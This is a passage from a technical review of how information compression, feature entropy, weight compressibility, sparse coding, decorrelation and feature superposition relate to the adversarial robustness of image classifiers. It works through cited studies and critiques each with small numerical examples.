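The first term on the right is the information z keeps about the clean image that the attacked image doesn't share. The last term is the information the two images share but z has lost. Yu and colleagues tried to make both small, and reported a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than earlier adversarial training methods. Their method needs an attack during training, so what the network learns to ignore depends on how good that attack is. *IB-RAR* (2023) applies an information penalty only to layers that already seem robust, and reports gains both with and without adversarial training.

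### Lower feature entropy and the meaning of redundancy

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, went further and claimed that adversarial examples can exist only if a network's features are redundant. They defined the redundancy of features T as

H(T) − H(T_min)

where T_min has the lowest entropy of any features that keep all the information about the label. Their theorem states that if T keeps all the label information and the classifier has adversarial examples, T can't be minimal.

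The proof in *One Bit Matters* constructs new features with lower entropy by giving every adversarial input the features of an arbitrarily chosen ordinary input. *One Bit Matters* asserts, but doesn't show, that the new features keep all the label information, and this can fail if the two inputs have different labels. Parity is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. If the label is the parity of a bit string, the minimal feature is also the parity, with one bit of entropy, yet flipping any bit of the string changes the label. Most people wouldn't call that flip an attack, because the true label changes too, but the paper's definition of an adversarial example doesn't require the true label to stay the same.

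In the same paper, the researchers trained networks to different levels of robustness by varying the share of attacked images in the training data, then estimated the entropy of the features used for the final decision. Entropy fell as accuracy under attack rose. This held for three attacks on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

These measurements can't establish that lower entropy caused the robustness, since adversarial training could have produced both. The researchers also measured entropy only on attacked images that fooled the network. A more robust network would be fooled by fewer images, and perhaps by different ones, so the entropy values may not be comparable across networks.

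Even if the pattern is real, whether it means less redundancy depends on the definition. Suppose a layer can carry 100 bits and has to convey one of ten equally common labels, which takes 3.3 bits. If the entropy of its features falls from 60 bits to 40, redundancy as defined in *One Bit Matters*, the entropy beyond what the label requires, falls from 56.7 bits to 36.7. Shannon's redundancy, the unused share of capacity, rises from 40% to 60%. The robust networks had discarded information that was irrelevant to the label, which left more of their capacity unused.

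This is closer to an error-correcting code than the paper's language suggests, although low entropy alone doesn't keep codewords far apart.

*One Bit Matters* recommends compressing images before classifying them, and suggests that high entropy could reveal an attack. One attack raised the estimated entropy of handwritten digit images from 1.74 to 4.84. But another attack, on CIFAR-10, raised it only from 9.595 to 9.621, a change that an entropy-based detector would probably miss.

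### Compressing the weights

Engineers also compress networks to save memory and computing time, by removing units or replacing a layer's weights with a simpler approximation. Compressing a network differs from compressing the information it carries. A huge network that nobody can simplify may give a one-bit answer, while a layer whose weights are easy to compress may still preserve all the information in its inputs. The layer's output may depend mainly on a few strong combinations of those inputs but carry every other combination faintly, so if nothing adds noise, the inputs can be recovered exactly.

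*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) explains how weights that are easy to compress can make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

1. Training for compressibility concentrates a layer's weights in a few units or directions. The layer stretches its input by a different factor in each direction, and these factors are its singular values. The layer is easy to simplify if a few of them are much larger than the rest.
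2. Suppose 100 singular values all equal 1, so that their squares add up to 100. If the layer has the same total but concentrates it in four directions, each of those has a singular value of 5. A perturbation in one of these directions grows fivefold instead of staying the same size.
3. Later layers can amplify the perturbation again. If the strongest directions of two such layers line up, it grows 25-fold. Barsbey and colleagues derived an upper limit on this growth for the whole network, with a correction for how well the layers line up.
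4. For a classifier with two classes, the average loss under attack is at most the loss on clean data plus the size of the perturbation, times the limit on growth, times the size of the final layer's weights.

An upper limit on vulnerability can rise without the true vulnerability rising, so the argument depends on the experiments. In the example with four directions, the single-layer formula gives a limit of 25, although the true maximum is 5.

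In the first of these, Barsbey and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and kept the total size of the first layer's weights fixed. Accuracy under attack fell sharply as the layer became more compressible. As the explanation predicts, the harmful perturbations also lined up more closely with the layer's strongest directions and grew larger relative to the signal from the clean image.

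The same loss of robustness appeared in larger image classifiers, including transformers. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack overall but did not remove the loss. The loss also carried over when the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze all but its last layer, and used it to classify CIFAR-10.

Making all the weights larger made networks easier to attack one image at a time. Concentrating the weights also made networks vulnerable to a single perturbation that worked on many images. This difference fits the proposed mechanism especially well, because a few strong directions shared by all inputs would produce the second weakness.

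The result depends on how much the network is compressed and how the size of its weights changes. A common penalty used to remove units also shrinks the weights, which makes the network less sensitive. In Barsbey and colleagues' tests, the harm from compression eventually outweighed this benefit. They cite studies in which sparse weights improved robustness, and one in which moderate sparsity helped but too much hurt. They reduced the harm in their own networks by keeping the strongest units similar in size. Their findings are a reason to be wary of concentrating weights, but they don't settle whether a network should keep less information about its input.

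### Why a smooth fit may need spare parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem that suggests another risk of making networks small. It concerns a network's Lipschitz constant, L, which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. A low L guarantees that small perturbations have small effects. For n training examples with d input values each, a model with p parameters that fits the training data closely must have an L of at least about

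√(nd/p)

Fitting the data at all takes roughly n parameters. To fit it with an L that doesn't grow with n or d, a model needs roughly nd parameters, or d times as many.

The proof counts functions, much as Shannon's counts codewords. In outline, for inputs with a typical length of 1:

1. In the distributions that the theorem covers, a smooth function of many inputs is almost constant. Its values typically vary by only about L/√d.
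2. Training labels contain random errors. The chance that one particular smooth function matches the errors on n examples is roughly e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions.
4. For at least one of them to match the errors, p has to be at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the limit on L.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. If the theorem applied without its unknown constant, a model with 1.5 million parameters would need an L about ten times as high as one with 154 million. The theorem only sets a minimum for L, so extra parameters don't guarantee a smooth fit. It also doesn't limit I(X;Z), so a network with spare parameters can still have a highly compressed representation.

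The theorem applies only to models that fit the labels more closely than the labels' random errors justify. It also requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, the property used in the first step, and real photographs may not. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for more general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough.

*Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work has extended the law to the error measures common in classification. It also describes a lower bound on L that grows as n^(1/d) for general bounded data. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound rules out very little.

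## Decorrelated, sparse and overlapping features

An information penalty limits how much information a layer keeps about its input, but not how the layer arranges it. A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents, such as an edge or the presence of fur. A layer can make its features uncorrelated, activate only a few at a time, or give them steadily smaller shares of the total variance. It can also store more features than it has units, so that they overlap. These arrangements can occur together. For example, a sparse code usually has overlapping features.

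### Decorrelated features

*Factorial codes* remove all dependence between units, but most training methods settle for removing correlations. The method in *Barlow Twins* does so without labels. It makes two distorted versions of each training image by cropping it at random and sometimes also mirroring it, changing its colours, blurring it or inverting its brightest pixels. The same network processes both versions, and training minimises

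Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across a batch of images, between output i for one version and output j for the other. The first part, the invariance term, is zero when every output responds the same way to both versions, so it rewards stability under distortion. The second part, the redundancy term, is zero when different outputs are uncorrelated.

The best value of λ was only 0.005, but the redundancy term still matters because 8,192 outputs form about 67 million ordered pairs. If every pair had a correlation of 0.01, the term would add about 34 to the loss. The invariance term would add roughly as much if each output's correlation between the two versions fell from 1 to 0.94.

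The researchers removed one term at a time and trained a simple classifier on the resulting features. The classifier was right on 71.4% of ImageNet photographs with both terms, 57.3% with only the invariance term, and 0.1% with only the redundancy term, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Without the redundancy term, every output can carry the same quantity, and without the invariance term, the outputs can reflect the random distortions and contain no information about the image.

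These figures are for ordinary photographs, so they measure how useful the features are, not how robust. The invariance term is the part of the loss that could make features robust. In the earlier calculation of optimal redundancy, the sum of the two correlated signals had a variance of 1.9 and their difference had a variance of 0.1. If each distorted version adds independent noise of variance 1, an output that carries the sum has a correlation of 0.66 between the two versions, but one that carries the difference has a correlation of only 0.09. The invariance term therefore penalises the difference much more heavily (0.83, compared with 0.12 for the sum). The redundancy term is zero for this pair of outputs, however noisy they are.

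With λ at 0.005, two outputs that both carry the sum have a total loss of 0.24, and the best decorrelated pair has a loss of 0.79. Without noise, the decorrelated pair has the lower loss. Repetition can therefore give a lower loss when noise is high, which matches the calculation of optimal redundancy. However, with thousands of outputs, the redundancy term adds a far larger penalty if they all carry the same signal, and the researchers chose λ for accuracy on clean images.

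Any stability the method produces is also limited to the distortions used in training, which do not include an attacker's perturbation. Accuracy fell when the researchers left out some of these distortions, and they suggested that the specific distortions control what the network learns. The loss also applies to the outputs of three extra layers, which the researchers discard after training. The classifier uses features from before those layers, and these features need not be uncorrelated.

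### Sparse features and competition

Sparse coding describes an input with a few active units from a large set. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, studied networks that find the activities a by minimising

½‖s − Φa‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

Here s is the image, and each column of Φ is the pattern that one unit represents. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the image, and the second penalises activity. The code is overcomplete if it has more units than inputs, as in one of their networks, which had 768 units for 256 pixels. Many combinations of activities can then rebuild the same image, and the second term favours those with little total activity.

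The units settle on a solution by competing. Each unit receives a drive that measures how well its pattern matches the image. Active units then reduce the drive of other units in proportion to the overlap between their patterns. Each unit outputs the amount by which its remaining drive exceeds the threshold λ.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the network has three units, with patterns (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The threshold is 0.1.

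1. For the image (1, 0), the drives are 1, 0.6 and 0.6. The first unit settles at 0.9 and subtracts 0.54 from each of the others. That leaves them with 0.06, so they stay silent.
2. If the image changes to (1, 0.4), the first unit's drive is still 1, because the change is at right angles to its pattern. An ordinary unit with the same threshold would still output 0.9.
3. In the sparse network, the second unit's drive has risen to 0.92. It becomes active and competes with the first. The two settle at 0.64 and 0.44.
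4. To bring the first unit back to 0.9, the image has to move further along that unit's pattern, to (1.26, 0.4).

The images that produce the same response from a unit form its response surface. This surface is flat for an ordinary unit. In the sparse network it bends away from the origin, because an image that resembles other patterns needs a stronger match to produce the same response. Paiton and colleagues measured this bending for 100 units at each network size, using 600 two-dimensional slices through the space of images for each unit. Nearly all the slices that mattered for natural images showed bending, which increased as the code became more overcomplete.

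An attack that follows the gradient moves at right angles to the surface on which a unit's response is constant. For an ordinary unit, this surface is flat, and the attack strengthens the response just by adding the unit's pattern to the image. If the surface is bent, the attack must also remove whatever resembles competing patterns, so the altered image should look more like the target feature. In one test on handwritten digits, an attack that turned a 1 into a 3 produced an image that looked somewhat like a 3.

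This argument predicts the direction of an attack but not its size. In the two-pixel example, competition makes the first unit more sensitive. At (1, 0.4), a perturbation of length 0.1 can change its output by 0.125, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary unit. Paiton and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis doesn't directly address how large a perturbation has to be, so that has to be determined by experiment.

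The researchers compared classifiers with sparse and ordinary first layers on handwritten digits and on small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks had the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy, and the researchers also matched how well their confidence reflected their accuracy. The attack changed each image, with no limit on the size of the change, until the classifier was 90% confident in a randomly chosen wrong class. Averaged over 10,000 test images, the change needed was larger for the sparse network in all but one comparison. The advantage was smaller for photographs and for deeper classifiers.

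The matched confidence makes this a fairly careful comparison, but it leaves out the distance to the decision boundary, which is the usual measure of robustness. A network can change its answer long before it is 90% confident in the new one, so a longer path to 90% doesn't prove that the boundary is farther away. Paiton and colleagues also tested only adversarial perturbations, though they cited other studies in which overcomplete sparse codes performed well under random noise.

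#### Competition across many layers

An ordinary layer does a rough version of the same calculation. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey, 2020) builds on earlier work showing that a layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative total, performs only one step of a sparse coding algorithm. In the example, one step gives outputs of 0.9, 0.82 and 0.18 for the image (1, 0.4). Adding the patterns in those proportions rebuilds the image as (1.50, 0.51), which is too large because the parts the patterns share are counted more than once. After full competition, the rebuilt image is (0.90, 0.35), which is closer to the original.

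Earlier researchers replaced the single step with repeated steps in each layer. This makes each layer more stable, but any remaining error passes to the next layer and can build up. Cazenavette and colleagues' method, deep pursuit, instead solves for all the layers together. In each round, every layer adjusts to the layer after it as well as the one before. The method also allows skip connections, which carry signals past one or more layers and are standard in large networks.

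Cazenavette and colleagues tested deep pursuit on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that changes every pixel by the same amount. In the version published in 2021, they reported that the main networks they compared were all about 90% accurate on clean images. Under attack, deep pursuit with skip connections was consistently more accurate than solving layer by layer. Without skip connections, it needed more rounds to reach about the same result, so the connections may account for much of the benefit.

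The evidence for deep pursuit is weaker than this consistency suggests. A network can easily resist a single-step attack by accident, as Korshunova and colleagues' tests of compressed networks showed. Cazenavette and colleagues calculated the attack through all the rounds of the algorithm, which is better than ignoring them, but an attack with many steps and many starting points would be a much more convincing test.

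### Graded features

Whitening gives all of a layer's modes the same variance, whereas in mouse visual cortex some modes vary much more than others. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons while mice saw 2,800 natural images, then ranked the modes of the responses by variance. The variance of the nth mode fell roughly as 1/n, a power law with an exponent close to 1.

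They explained the exponent by smoothness, meaning that similar images should produce similar responses. The argument is easiest to follow when the stimulus is a single angle, such as the orientation of a stripe:

1. The nth mode of the response goes through n cycles as the angle makes a full turn. Its squared slope is therefore about n² times its variance.
2. If the variance falls as 1/n^α, the total squared slope is proportional to the sum of n²/n^α over all modes.
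3. This sum stays finite as the number of modes grows only if α is greater than 3. Otherwise, fine modes make the response infinitely sensitive to tiny changes in angle.
4. If the stimulus can vary in d independent ways, the nth mode has a frequency of only about n^(1/d), and the condition becomes α > 1 + 2/d.

For natural images, d is large, so the lower limit on the exponent is just above 1. An exponent near 1 therefore spreads the variance almost as evenly as is possible for a smooth code. Stringer and colleagues also showed the mice simpler images that varied along fewer dimensions, and the variance fell faster, as the theory predicts.

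Whitening can therefore produce a very sensitive code. If 100 modes encode an angle with a total variance of 1, the average squared slope is about 3,400 when the modes have equal variances, compared with 1.5 when the variance of mode n falls as 1/n⁴.

A spectrum that meets the condition does not guarantee a smooth code. Randomly swapping a network's responses to different images would leave the spectrum unchanged, just as it would leave mutual information unchanged. A network with a finite number of modes also has a finite total slope whatever its spectrum's exponent, so the condition sets no exact limit for such a network.

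Nassar and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested the idea by training artificial networks with a penalty that pushed their variances towards 1/n, and reported that these networks were more robust to adversarial attacks. This is more direct evidence than the recordings from mice, because the researchers changed the spectrum themselves. But a penalty on the spectrum can also change other properties of a network, and the benefit may have come from a smoother response rather than from an exponent of exactly 1.

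### Overlapping features

A layer with d units can hold only d features at right angles to one another. If it stores more, some must overlap, which is called superposition. This is common in image classifiers. For example, ResNet-18 chooses among the 1,000 ImageNet classes using a layer with 512 units.

#### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units stores three features as directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the layer's values are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. The simplest way to read feature j is to measure how far these values point along vⱼ, which gives

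aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The sum is interference from the other features. At 120 degrees, each product vⱼ·vᵢ is −½, so the readout of the first feature is a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃.

If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the readouts are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, which recovers the features exactly. If the first two features are both active, their readouts fall to ½ each. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the layer's values are zero. This interference is rare when each feature is seldom active. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active at once only 0.7% of the time.

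Competition can remove some of this interference. When the first two features are both active, a sparse coding network with a very low threshold recovers strengths of 1, 1 and 0, while the simple readout gives ½, ½ and −1. The harm from overlap therefore depends partly on how later layers decode the features.

#### How an attacker uses the overlap

An attacker can activate combinations of features that rarely occur naturally. Suppose a feature overlaps slightly with 100 others, with a dot product of 0.1 with each. Raising all 100 by 0.05 changes the first feature's readout by 0.5, whereas random changes of the same size would mostly cancel.

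Whether this can change a classifier's answer depends on how the features are arranged. A classifier that names the strongest of the three features at 120 degrees is always right, because each readout equals 1.5 times the feature's strength minus an amount that is the same for all three. An attacker can change the answer only by making another feature the strongest, which also changes the correct answer.

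When four features are placed in two dimensions, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each feature's readout is its own strength minus that of the opposite feature, which makes an attack possible.

| Feature | Strength before attack | Readout before | Strength after attack | Readout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 (opposite 1) | 0 | −1.00 | 0.07 | −0.86 |
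| 4 (opposite 2) | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.87 |

The attack changes no strength by more than 0.07. Feature 1 is still the strongest, but the classifier now chooses feature 2. Without overlap, the attacker would have to change the strengths of features 1 and 2 by 0.1 each to make them equal. Competition can't help, because the layer's values are the same as if feature 3 were absent and features 1 and 2 had strengths of 0.86 and 0.87.

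#### Experiments with small networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first linked this kind of overlap to adversarial attacks, in networks that compress features into fewer units and then reconstruct them. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable. The paper left open how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, and noted other compelling theories that don't involve it.

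In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them, with features active from 10% to 100% of the time. They then attacked each network with a perturbation 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but dipped clearly when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

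Changing how often features are active also changes the data, so superposition wasn't the only difference between these networks. Gorton and Lewis replied that rarer features should make a network harder to attack, because an attack can act through fewer active units. If they are right, the experiment underestimates the effect of superposition.

They also tested the opposite direction and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the network trained without it had about twice as much interference. But some adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Like the dip for opposite pairs, this suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

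Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task much like the four-feature example. A small network received evidence for several classes and had to name the class with the most. Because the rule is known, they could check that an attack hadn't changed the correct answer. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps alone and compared it with the attacks that projected gradient descent found. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

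When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested. This is strong evidence about the small network, but a wide enough layer also lets the network learn the exact rule, which by definition has no adversarial examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly points out that adding dimensions increases a network's capacity, so it is not the same as removing overlap at a fixed width.

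The overlaps also helped explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently when the classes' evidence was independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the evidence was strongly correlated in a fixed pattern, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

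#### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the final decision. They asked whether the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target.

| Width of the narrow layer on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Correlation between predicted and actual changes |
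|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The prediction works well for very narrow layers, but those networks are also much less accurate. At a width of 10, which provides one dimension per class, overlap between classes predicts the attacks poorly. A strong penalty on the size of the weights had a similar effect to a narrow layer, because the network then used only a few of its 384 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition can be enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. Whether it is enough depends on how the features are arranged, as the example with three features at 120 degrees shows.

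Gorton and Lewis examined ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's values from a few active features in a large learned set. The autoencoders rebuilt the values of more robust classifiers with less error. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and said they knew of no other explanation. But a robust classifier may ignore more of the image's fine detail, which would also make its layers easier to rebuild.

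They also found that an attack with many steps raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. An attack through interference should raise the number, but it could also rise because the autoencoder had learned from clean images and needed more features to describe unfamiliar values.

#### Whether less overlap causes robustness

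Adversarial training may reduce superposition only as a side effect of dropping weak features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested. At two of those levels, ordinary training dropped none. With fewer features to store, the network had less superposition.

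If the network became robust by dropping features that were easy to disturb, the lower overlap may have contributed little. But the experiment almost guaranteed that the network would drop these features. The weak features had strengths of at most 0.2, while the attacks had a length of roughly 0.9 or more, so an attack could erase or imitate any weak feature. Elimadi's measure of superposition also falls automatically when a network drops features.

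Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more serious problem for the causal claim. They used a sparse autoencoder to measure each feature's share of a layer's total activity, then estimated how many features the layer uses from the entropy of those shares. Four features with equal shares count as four. Four with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits and count as 2^1.75, or about 3.4. Dividing this count by the number of units in the layer gives their measure of superposition.

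By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while making the network more robust. Superposition rose when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, and fell when the task was hard or the network small. This pattern held for several network designs on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. If the measure is sound, a network can become more robust without reducing superposition.

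The measure is limited because it counts features but does not account for the angles between them. A network could use more features yet arrange them to interfere less where it matters. Bereska and colleagues also interpret the count as the number of neurons needed to avoid interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem. That theorem gives the number of digits needed to send a sequence of symbols, so it supports their interpretation only by analogy.

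A direct test would reduce the overlap in a trained network without changing its width or the features it needs, then measure its accuracy on clean and attacked images. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists as an open question whether reducing overlap would improve robustness. The test is harder with real images because researchers can't calculate the correct label after a perturbation, as they can in the small networks.
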